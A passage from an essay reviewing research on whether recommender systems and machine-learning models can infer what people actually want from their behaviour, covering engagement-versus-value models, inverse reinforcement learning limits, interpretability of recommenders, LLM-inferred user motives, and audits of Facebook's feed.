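In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users without an impulsive self, who always choose the available option worth most to them at the time. In each round the platform shows two items, and the user takes one of them or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else. These values average zero across all users, so if 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Every option's value also varies a little at random, so choices are not completely predictable.

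In Besbes and colleagues' model, engagement is the chance that a user takes either of the two items shown. Their formulas put it at 84% when both items are popular. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the chance rises to nearly 100% for a fan of that item but falls to 76% for anyone else. If one user in 100 is a fan, the loss across the other 99 outweighs the gain. They prove that, if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. This happens because a click counts the same however much the user values the item. The platform therefore never finds out who the fans are, and they go on choosing sensibly between two items that mean little to them.

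Besbes and colleagues also propose a policy that begins by showing one item of each type. After every choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to popular items only if that probability falls below its starting value. For a platform that weights the next round 99% as heavily as the present one, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average user value by 53.4%.

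The size of that gain depends on an unusual and extreme assumption, that fans of niche items are vanishingly rare and care about those items in proportion to their own rarity. Practically all the extra value therefore goes to a tiny group. If these fans liked niche items only twice as much as popular ones, the average gain would be negligible. The lesson about clicks would still hold, because it depends only on some difference in how much people care.

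This failure is much easier to repair than the one in feed A. The policy infers wants from choices alone, which works because people in the model choose what is best for them. Once a fan has been offered a niche item a few times, their choices are good evidence of what they want. Offering more variety to the user of feed A would not help in the same way, because they may take actions they would rather not have taken.

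### Any want can fit any behaviour

Session lengths capture little of what a person does, and more data might help a platform infer what that person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and so would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

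Their paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a field that tries to infer what an agent is after from what it does. They split a person into two parts. The reward function gives how good each action is for the person in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense along with their biases and lapses. The observer's task is to solve

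planner(reward) = behaviour

for the reward, knowing only the right-hand side. The submarine commander would have the same trouble without a figure for the speed of sound.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

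The pantry owner eats crisps from a bag on the counter, doesn't walk to the garage for one, and orders small bags on a Sunday. The sensible account is that the owner likes crisps moderately and has trouble resisting a bag within reach. But the same behaviour fits an owner with no weakness, who wants crisps when the bag is on the counter, doesn't want them when it is in the garage, wants small bags on Sundays, and always does what they want. It also fits an owner who wants nothing and acts only from habit, or one who wants to do the opposite of everything they do and always fails. All these accounts predict the same behaviour under all conditions, so changing the conditions can't show which is right.

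When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd accounts add only a line or two of code to the behaviour, such as an instruction to reward whatever this person does, so they are about as simple as any account can be.

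Reversing both the wants and the planner in the sensible account gives a second account that predicts the same behaviour. In this second account, the person wants the exact opposite of what the sensible account says, and the planner reliably pursues the opposite of what the person wants. Writing it down takes two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to tell a person's wants from their reverse.

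Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for programming languages in which the basic operations are short to write. Someone could rig a language to make the sensible account the shortest, but only by already knowing which account was sensible. They only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, on the grounds that it would have to include how much people err, and when. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. An account of what those people wanted would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of good, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor can't single out the sensible account,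 because its reversed twin is about as simple.

People work out one another's wants every day, and often agree. If a friend finishes a bag of crisps and groans, nobody concludes that the friend ate them in order to groan. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and attribute it to shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply them, so the designers of a machine would have to build them in.

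An observer could also try to get a principled theory of the planner by treating apparent mistakes as the best use of limited brainpower in the conditions that shaped human minds. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject its assumption that people want roughly what evolution favoured. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem either, because answering a question is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that people are trying to answer truthfully.

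The theorem shows only that behaviour can't reveal anything about a person's wants without some assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, with a few modest assumptions, enough data could determine the rest. Revealed preference is one assumption that is strong enough to always give an answer. Newer proposals use weaker assumptions that allow for people acting against their own wants.

### Separating fast and slow returns

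In the two-selves model, user value affects only one visible action, the decision to open the app. The user either keeps coming or leaves for good, so the platform learns that something is wrong only after the user has left. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues instead let the rate of visits rise and fall with the user's experience. They assume that a moreish session brings people back soon but its effect then fades, while a valuable session keeps bringing them back for longer.

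They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use such models too. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

The sum runs over the times t′ of all earlier sessions, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit if there had been no earlier sessions. For each session, α₁ is the expected number of further visits it triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the expected number it triggers through value. Both depend on the items the user saw and on two hidden vectors describing the user, one for moreishness and one for value. The impulse effect decays at rate β₁, which is larger than β₂, the decay rate of the value effect.

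In most of the simulations, the effect of impulse decays at rate β₁ = 4 and the effect of value at rate β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.4, impulse adds 1.6 visits a day immediately after a session and value adds 0.4. A day later, impulse adds 0.03 and value adds 0.15. So visits within hours of a session mostly reflect moreishness, and later ones mostly reflect value.

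The sum of two exponential curves that decay at different rates can be separated into those curves in only one way. Agarwal and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough visits, an analyst can recover both user vectors and then rank items by value alone. The proof requires that sessions have varied content and that the choice of what to show doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real feeds would normally break the second condition because they use the record of earlier visits to choose items.

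Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model the method assumes. The method recovered the hidden vectors well when the decay rates were far apart and badly when they were equal. The experiment that varied this gap used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app twenty times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool the records of people who behave very similarly, which would add the assumption that those people want the same things.

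The mathematics separates a slow effect from a fast one, but treating the slow effect as value is a further assumption. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. If someone has opened the same app every morning for six years and wishes they could stop, their visits would add to the slow effect, and the system would treat the items they saw as valuable. Agarwal and colleagues defend the method by citing evidence that value and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect it to point in the right direction more often than engagement does, at least across many users. That seems plausible for a service people can easily forget about, but less so for one they open by reflex.

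### Trusting one signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt use data closer to an ordinary engagement log. They treat value as a hidden variable underlying many recorded behaviours. To estimate it, they choose one behaviour as an anchor and assume how it relates to value. A natural candidate is a user's click on a button to see less of something.

A made-up example shows how an anchor can calibrate the other signals. Suppose a platform showed 100,000 posts. People watched 50,000 of them to the end and pressed the button on 400, including 80 they had watched to the end. Assume that people press the button only on posts they don't value, and that they have a 1% chance of pressing it on each of those, whether or not they watched to the end. The 400 presses then imply 40,000 unvalued posts. Since people watched a fifth of the pressed posts to the end, they probably watched about a fifth of all the unvalued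 posts to the end, or 8,000. The other 42,000 completed views were of posts people valued, so a completed view indicates about an 84% chance that the person valued the post.

These estimates depend on how people use the button. If they press it on only one in 150 of the posts they don't value, the estimate from the same log falls from 60,000 valued posts to 40,000. The assumption that watching to the end makes no difference to whether people press the button is also doubtful for content that keeps people watching, because someone absorbed in the feed may not stop to press anything. A platform could then mistake its most compulsive videos for its most valued ones.

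Besbes and colleagues note that the anchor method aims to determine whether someone values an item, not how much, but their niche fans needed the platform to know how much. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method still relies on engagement signals to measure value. This is fair, but the anchor is a better kind of engagement signal because people press such a button to tell the platform something.

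### Giving temptation its own term

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make the conflict part of each choice. Every item has an enrichment E, which is the good it does the user, and a temptation T, which is its immediate pull. A user chooses the option with the highest choice score, and afterwards rates it according to a rating score:

choice score = cE + (1 − c)T

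rating score = rE + (1 − r)T

The numbers c and r, both between 0 and 1, are the weights people give to enrichment when they choose something and when they rate it. The key assumption is that r is larger than c, because rating usually involves more reflection.

Suppose a reality show has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5, and a documentary has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 7. With c = 0.25 and r = 0.75, typical values in the paper's simulations, the two equations give the reality show an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8, and the documentary an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4. If the analyst swapped the values of c and r, assuming that choices reflect enrichment more than ratings do, the same scores would give the reality show an enrichment of 8 and the documentary 4. The analyst's conclusion about which programme is better for the person therefore depends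 on the assumption about r and c.

Knowing the enrichment of every item isn't enough to make good recommendations, because the user may not choose what the system suggests. Anwar and colleagues describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do. They therefore try to maximise the enrichment of what the user ends up doing, including activities outside the platform. If the alternative is online gambling, their system might suggest an entertaining science programme. If the alternative is revising for an exam, it might suggest something dull so that the student goes back to work.

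In simulations where the platform's items were generally better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks did more good than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from those worse alternatives. When the alternatives were better, both methods did harm by keeping people on the platform.

Anwar and colleagues report that their system beat all the others they tried. They tested it on simulated users, and on film ratings from the MovieLens website with simulated clicks. For the film data, they assumed that temptation had no effect on ratings, fitted their model, and treated the fitted model as the truth when they compared systems. The comparison therefore shows how much the system would help if the model described people accurately, but it can't show whether the model does. The method also uses more than behaviour in the narrow sense, because ratings are a kind of statement and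 the platform has to know how enriching people's alternatives are on average, perhaps from a short survey.

### What a wrong assumption does to the answer

An observer with a wrong theory of how someone plans can still infer what that person wants, and may become very sure of the answer. Steinhardt and Evans demonstrate this with a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. They fitted a model which assumed that she acted optimally apart from random slips. An optimal agent would either do the task on the first day or never do it, so after six days of waiting the model assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to Alice than the effort. When she did finish, the estimate went back to roughly where it had begun, because the model treated the whole episode as the result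 of random slips. A second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

An observer who is wrong about what someone believes can also misread what they want. If a person walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting a password may likewise appear to enjoy resetting it.

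Accurately predicting a person's behaviour is only weak evidence that a model has identified what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error elsewhere might bring it below 99%, and choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what the person wants. Online records make this worse because they may show months of reading course notes but not the exam. A more detailed record could reveal the difference, since people who study towards a goal probably read differently from people who love course notes. Steinhardt and Evans find that reasonable, but warn that models that include the real mechanism have sometimes predicted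 less accurately than cruder ones.

The same thing happens to a platform that applies revealed preference to feed A. It assumes that p is zero, counts all nine items as wanted, and estimates the session's value to the user at 9 when the true value is 1. As the items become harder to resist and sessions grow to ten items, its estimate rises to 10 while the true value falls to zero. A platform can also underestimate what the user wants. If it assumed that everyone stops wanting more after five items on average, it would conclude that four of the nine items in feed B were compulsive and cut short a session that the user was enjoying.

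## Does an accurate predictor contain a model of the person?

The neural network that predicts likes and clicks starts without a theory of the user, unlike the platform that misjudged feed A, which applied a bad one. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its predictions are good, and one way to predict people well might be to represent why they act. If so, a model of what people want could form inside a recommender without anyone designing it.

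Suppose the pantry has to predict one household's eating with bags on the counter and bags in the garage, on Sundays and after work, with guests in the house and during a January diet. A table of frequencies needs an entry for every combination. A model with one number for the owner's appetite, one for the pull of food within reach and one for the strength of their plans could predict eating in all of them, including combinations missing from the records. When the data are varied enough, representing these causes takes fewer numbers than listing every combination, so training may well produce a model that represents them.

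Steinhardt has suggested a standard for judging such a model. An inferred quantity, such as how much the owner wants crisps, is right if it supports good predictions in a wide variety of situations, including new ones and ones in which somebody has intervened. A number that fits only the evenings with a bag on the counter fails. (Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed accounts would pass, since they make the right predictions everywhere, but a model has to be very good before that becomes the main worry.)

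Another argument against is that a simpler rule can predict equally well. If the bag has always been on the counter, "this household empties bags" predicts as well as a theory of appetite and self-control. A feed's logs mostly come from one app with one layout, where wants and habits usually predict the same next action, so representing them separately does little to improve a network's predictions.

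The claim that a recommender has a model of what people want could mean three things. The weakest, read-out, is that an engineer could tell from the pantry's internal numbers that the owner would rather have small bags. That information might still have no effect on what the pantry orders. To show use, the engineer would have to change those numbers and see the order change. A further claim, separation, is that the pantry represents the owner's want for crisps apart from the habit of eating whatever is in reach. Without separation, the pantry couldn't base its orders on the want alone.

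### Accurate orbits without gravity

Nobody has a true model of a person to compare a network with, but physicists have one for planets. Kepler described the shapes of orbits well enough to predict them, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also covered much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits had also found Newton's law.

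They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions in randomly generated solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already kept track of masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. For our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

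They also repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas in the network's predictions, all of them nonsense. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they applied the same program to the predictions of a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

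Vafa and colleagues call this kind of test an inductive bias probe, because it shows how a network tends to generalize from few examples. They also used it on Othello, a two-player game of placing pieces on a 64-square board. They trained networks on lists of moves, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. To test whether the networks tracked the board, they randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on a few labelled examples. A network that tracked the board would give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and would tend to give different answers for different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for the first and 0.62 for the second. A transformer with no earlier training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other types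 of network, learning the game raised the first score and lowered the second.

The networks had mostly learned which moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. More generally, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

A recommender may well treat a person who loves crisps the same as one who merely can't resist them, as long as both will finish the next bag. To tell them apart, it would need records of situations in which the two behave differently, and enough of those records to affect its training loss.

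More varied training data can help. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared an Othello network trained on computer-generated games with one trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced a network's chosen move with another legal one mid-game, the first network carried on almost perfectly, while the second failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games probably cover fewer positions. A recommender's logs have a similar gap, because they mostly record responses to items that an earlier version of the system predicted people would respond to.

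Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation, so the orbit result also doesn't rule out learning gravity from positions. To do the same for people, a designer would need the kind of mathematical theory that psychology mostly lacks.

### A predictor of human choices

The best evidence that a single network can predict people in many settings comes from Centaur, a large language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained further on the records of 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks. The records contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, Centaur predicts people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues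 also found that it could predict choices when they changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some new domains. By Steinhardt's standard, its ability to predict choices under these changes counts in its favour.

One of the experiments, the two-step task, was designed to distinguish habit from planning. In a common version, the player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure wherever it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. Suppose ship A happens to land on ship B's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player acting from habit picks ship A again, because that choice just led to treasure, while a player who plans picks ship B, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people act mostly from habit, some mostly plan, and others mix the two.

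When Centaur played the game by itself, its runs ranged from habit to planning in much the same proportions as people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that this match in behaviour doesn't show that the same process produced it, and that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by planning ahead. But a network could have learned such a mechanism without anyone building it in, so the objection doesn't settle whether Centaur plans ahead. Finding out would require looking inside the network or changing the game in ways that its training data didn't cover. Centaur's accuracy in predicting individual choices in this task is also fairly modest. Its average loss of 0.51 corresponds to giving the option that the person chose a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

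Other critics tested whether Centaur needs to know what the experiment is about. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised cognitive models even without a description of the task, when it had only the person's earlier choices. In other tasks, where the researchers removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than the specialised models. The paper attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, someone who has pressed the left button five times in a row is likely to press it again, whatever the buttons do.

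Ding and Liu tested Centaur with the instructions removed, with everything except the choices removed, and with misleading instructions. It still generally outperformed the cognitive models. A commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that they tested only four tasks, and that Centaur still did best with the full context. It therefore evidently uses some information about the task. But the commentator also thinks that Ding and Liu have shifted the burden of proof. That seems right, because if a model can beat theories of decision-making without knowing what the decision is about, its success there can't come from understanding the decision.

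Centaur also differs from people in ways that its choices alone don't reveal. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", which would suit a company that only wants to predict behaviour.

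### What researchers have found inside recommenders

A recommender's vector for a user is hard to interpret because each number in it takes part in representing many things. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, used a method that researchers had developed for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given input. It then reconstructs the original vector from the list. Its training loss is

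loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction and the hᵢ are the features. The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing.

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a small transformer on the MovieLens film ratings to predict the next film in each person's history. They then trained an autoencoder to rewrite the transformer's 64-number vectors as 2,048 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. The vectors rebuilt from these features kept 96% of the variation in the originals, and the recommender's accuracy hardly changed when it used them instead.

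The recommender was trained only on which films people rated and in what order, without titles, descriptions or genres. But one feature had a correlation of 0.71 with whether a film was horror, and another had a correlation of 0.64 with science fiction. Correlations were lower for broad genres, at 0.32 for drama and 0.29 for crime. Averaged over all genres, the best feature had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the network's original numbers. Other features responded to Japanese anime, the *Star Wars* series, films in languages other than English and films from the 1980s. This supports the optimistic case to some extent, because a network trained only to predict the next film learned facts about films that nobody had given it.

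The recommender also uses these features. Klenitskiy and colleagues changed the value of one feature at a time while the recommender was running, a method called steering. One user's recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers. When they set the science fiction feature very high, every film on the list was science fiction, though many were still action films or thrillers. Setting the feature to a negative value removed science fiction from another user's list. Across all users, a genre's share of the recommendations rose steadily as they turned up its feature. Small changes usually reduced the accuracy and variety of the recommendations by less than 10%, but large ones could reduce them much more.

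There is evidence both that genres can be read out of the network and that the network uses them. But the reported features describe films, and none represents what a person endorses as distinct from what they tend to watch. Turning up the science fiction feature gives a person more science fiction whether they love it or are trying to watch less of it. Klenitskiy and colleagues looked for features that matched a film's genre, series, language or year, so they would not have noticed one that meant "watches these when too tired to choose", even if the network contained it. MovieLens also has no data they could have used to check such a feature.

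### A profile that doesn't steer

A plain-English description of a person looks more like a model of them than a vector does. In one type of recommender, a language model reads someone's reviews and writes a short profile of their tastes. A second model predicts the person's rating of a film from the profile and the film's details. Users can read and correct their profiles. Mamie and van den Bergh rebuilt such a system and tested whether corrections make any difference (*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, 2026).

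They took a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies and rewrote it to make crime and mystery thrillers the person's favourite genre. The system then scored 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime. The average predicted rating rose by 0.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rose by 0.09 for crime films and 0.06 for romance films, a difference small enough to be chance. The crime films moved up by an average of about four places out of 330, which could also be chance.

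Mamie and van den Bergh then changed the network's internal numbers directly, pushing them from the pattern typical of a romance profile towards that of a crime profile. They tracked the change with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the person's preferred genre from these numbers. The probe's estimate for crime rose from 6% to 100%, but the crime films' average position in the ranking moved by no more than 0.2 places.

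Mamie and van den Bergh acknowledge that the change in the probe was partly guaranteed, because they pushed the numbers in the direction that the probe measures. More importantly, the ranking stayed the same. Anyone who had looked only at the probe would have concluded that the system now represented this person as a crime fan. Vafa and colleagues point out more generally that researchers may be able to read many different things from a network's internal numbers, but a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

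Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to the system's training. The training data included only films that each user had chosen to watch and review, so it had no examples of people paired with films that didn't interest them. The system could lower its loss by learning how generous each user's ratings were and how good each film was, without learning which films suited which people. In a test with film descriptions, the profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings and the film for 35.5%. Only 16.1% came from the combination of the two, which is the part that would reflect personal taste.

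They also had the profile system rank one film that a user had reviewed among 99 that the user had never interacted with. On average, it placed the reviewed film at the 51st percentile, no better than chance. Ranking by popularity, which gives everyone the same list, placed it at the 70th, and a standard method trained to rank items placed it at the 81st. The profile system had done almost as well as the best standard methods on the usual benchmark, but that benchmark only involves reordering films the user has already chosen, so it doesn't test whether a system can predict what a user would choose.

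Mamie and van den Bergh expect that edits to the profile would affect the system's output if it were trained to rank, with mismatched pairs of people and films included. That seems likely, since the standard method learned to rank from the same data. Users would then have control over genres. But whether "likes crime thrillers" meant that the person was glad to have watched them would still depend on what the language model wrote in the profile and how the ranker learned to use it.

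### Asking a language model for the motive

One response to the inversion problem is to have a language model infer people's motives and write them down, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Behavior Latticing*. Their system takes screenshots of everything a person does on their computer for several days. Language models turn the screenshots into factual observations, group observations that repeat one another or seem to conflict, and write an "insight" about the motivation behind each group. One observation can support many insights. The system repeats this process across days, so the final insights draw on patterns from the whole period.

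Zhao and colleagues compared the new system with General User Models, a leading system that also works from computer use but mostly describes what people do. For one participant, the older system recorded that they used a timer website as part of a work routine. The new one inferred that the participant's productivity tools reflected an intention to work but did not always guide what the participant did, and that the participant often turned to them only after tasks had piled up. This is an attempt to separate what the participant means to do from what the participant does. None of the features that Klenitskiy and colleagues reported separated the two.

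Zhao and colleagues counted a motivation as correct if the participant agreed with the sentence "this statement about me is accurate". Nine participants gave 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the older system's statements 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. For depth, or whether a statement revealed something important about who the person is, the insights averaged 1.17 and the older statements −0.37.

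Those ratings show that people recognised themselves in the insights, which doesn't prove that the insights were true. Psychologists have long known that people will accept vague personality descriptions as accurate even when everyone receives the same one. Zhao and colleagues could have checked for this by mixing in insights written about other participants. The most enthusiastic comments came from people who felt they had learned something new about themselves. Their agreement is the weakest evidence, because they had no earlier belief to compare the insight with. Some participants rejected what they read. One objected that the system had data on her only from spring break, and another agreed that cooking with friends competed with his research but denied that this was a problem.

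In a second experiment, with 12 new participants, Zhao and colleagues gave the insights to an AI agent that proposed ways to help with current tasks. For someone writing a report, an agent given only the task proposed an outline. The agent with insights was also told that this person switched between websites when the work felt uncertain, and it proposed splitting the report into small steps with scheduled breaks. Across 140 proposals, participants rated how well each one addressed their underlying needs on a scale from 1 to 7. The proposals based on insights averaged 4.60 and the others 3.84, while both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that the agent used the inferred motives to make proposals that fit people's needs better. But participants rated the proposals before trying them, so the ratings don't show whether they would have been glad of the help.

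### Inferring a shopper's beliefs

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* applies a similar idea to shopping on Amazon. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and the system tries to infer these from a shopper's actions. A language model first summarises each click. It then reconstructs what else was on the page, because a choice is more informative when the alternatives are known. It uses both to infer several possible beliefs. For example, a shopper who picked a "Cashmere Vanilla" air freshener in tasselled ceramic from eight versions might value "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". The system removes near-duplicates, keeps up to 50 beliefs and writes seven different personas that could explain them. The process costs about $79 per shopper.

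The researchers tested the personas on shoppers who had also taken personality tests, answered surveys and given interviews. They used several measures of success, so their evaluation comes closer than most to Steinhardt's standard.

| Task | What counted as correct | With inferred personas | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action (15 shoppers) | The exact action in the log | 25.7% | 19.1% with no persona |
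| Predict what people shop for later (27 shoppers) | Product categories in later sessions | A correct category in the top three for everyone | For 89% of shoppers when always guessing the most popular categories |
| Predict personality (46 shoppers) | The person's own test scores, from 1 to 5 | Average error of 0.76 | 0.84 when using published averages |
| Predict shopping attitudes (46 shoppers) | The person's own survey answers | 76.6% accuracy | 71.9% when a model answers directly from one persona |

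The researchers also tried personas based on the interviews, personality tests and surveys. With these, the language model predicted the next action correctly only 17.1% of the time, which was worse than with no persona. The researchers caution against concluding that the inferred personas reflect a better understanding of people. Inferred personas describe specific shopping episodes, which may just be a more convenient format for predicting the next click. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, accuracy on the next action is a poor test of how well a persona describes someone.

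The personality results are weaker than they appear in the table. Predicting the average score of these 46 shoppers for everyone would have produced an error of 0.66, lower than the system's 0.76. That guess requires knowing the scores in advance, but it contains no information about how the shoppers differ. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. When the language model relied on a single persona, the correlation was slightly negative because the model tended to stereotype people, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Using several personas and moving uncertain predictions towards the population average both reduced this problem.

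None of the four tasks tests for separation, and the system's design works against it. The researchers assume that people act rationally, meaning that their beliefs and the options they saw can explain what they did. But they also note that shoppers get distracted by promotions and make choices they might not repeat an hour later. If someone bought the tasselled air freshener because a discount was about to expire, the system could still record a taste for subtle luxury.

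## How far do engagement-ranked feeds depart from what people say they want?

In an audit, researchers compare a feed with what its user wants, without looking inside the model that ranked it. They record what the platform would have shown, ask the user about each item, and check whether the items near the top are the ones the user most wants to see. The answers are stated preferences, which can be wrong in their own ways, but they are separate from the clicks that the platform learned from. Audits of Facebook and Twitter provide the best direct evidence.

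### Posts from friends on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied whether algorithms absorb more of people's biases when they learn from quick, unthinking behaviour. They compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from what people do as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from friend requests, which people make less often and with more at stake. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking harder about adding a friend than about responding to a post. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers usually vary).

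For the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. The interviewer noted the apparent race of whoever wrote each of the first 60 posts, and the user rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it). Nobody told the users that the study was about race. When interviewers asked 50 of them at the end what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race.

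Posts that people rated higher tended to appear higher in Facebook's feed. But when a user rated two posts equally, a post from a friend of the same race appeared 1.19 places higher on average than one from a friend of a different race. The users' ratings showed no reliable difference by race. Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a difference of 1.11 places.

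Posts by Muslim friends ranked only one place in 60 lower in a Hindu user's feed, a small difference that Kleinberg et al. describe as "much lower in the feed". It looks large only because stated preferences had so little effect on the order. In the American audit, a post by a same-race friend from the bottom quarter of a user's ratings ranked about as high as a post by a friend of another race from the next quarter up, so moving up a quarter in the ratings also raised a post by only about one place. If the other steps were similar, a post from the top quarter would appear just three or four places above one from the bottom quarter. This weak link between ratings and rank affected posts by all friends, and it seems a bigger departure from what people said they wanted than the racial difference.

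Some of that looseness may be because the audit measured only how well Facebook ordered these 60 posts. Facebook had already picked them from a larger stock, so the posts people least wanted may never have reached the list.

Agan and colleagues found no detectable racial difference in People You May Know, using data from 436 of the American users. They could rule out a same-race advantage of more than 0.19 places. In India the estimate was about a fifth of a place, but with fewer users they could not rule out an advantage as large as 0.84. This contrast with News Feed fits the idea that algorithms learn more bias from quick behaviour, though the two algorithms also differ in many other ways. The survey question also differed. For friend suggestions, interviewers asked how familiar the person was, not how much the user wanted them as a friend, so the audit can't show that People You May Know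 follows what people want.

For 104 of the users, interviewers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Same-race friends had written 44.7% of the ten posts that people rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently responded to. The feed's share was between the other two and slightly closer to the share among the posts people rated highest. The 59.9% figure partly reflects the feed's order, since people can respond only to posts they have seen. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because the algorithm makes people less likely to see a post from another group and people are then less likely to respond to it.

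The American users were 27 years old on average, and a larger share of them were women, Asian or college graduates than in the general population. Weighting the results to match the population made little difference.

### Choosing films against the clock

Agan and colleagues tested the effect of speed more directly in an online experiment. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender, so the same film could appear to be recommended by someone from the participant's own group or by someone outside it. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and were told this was not much time. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

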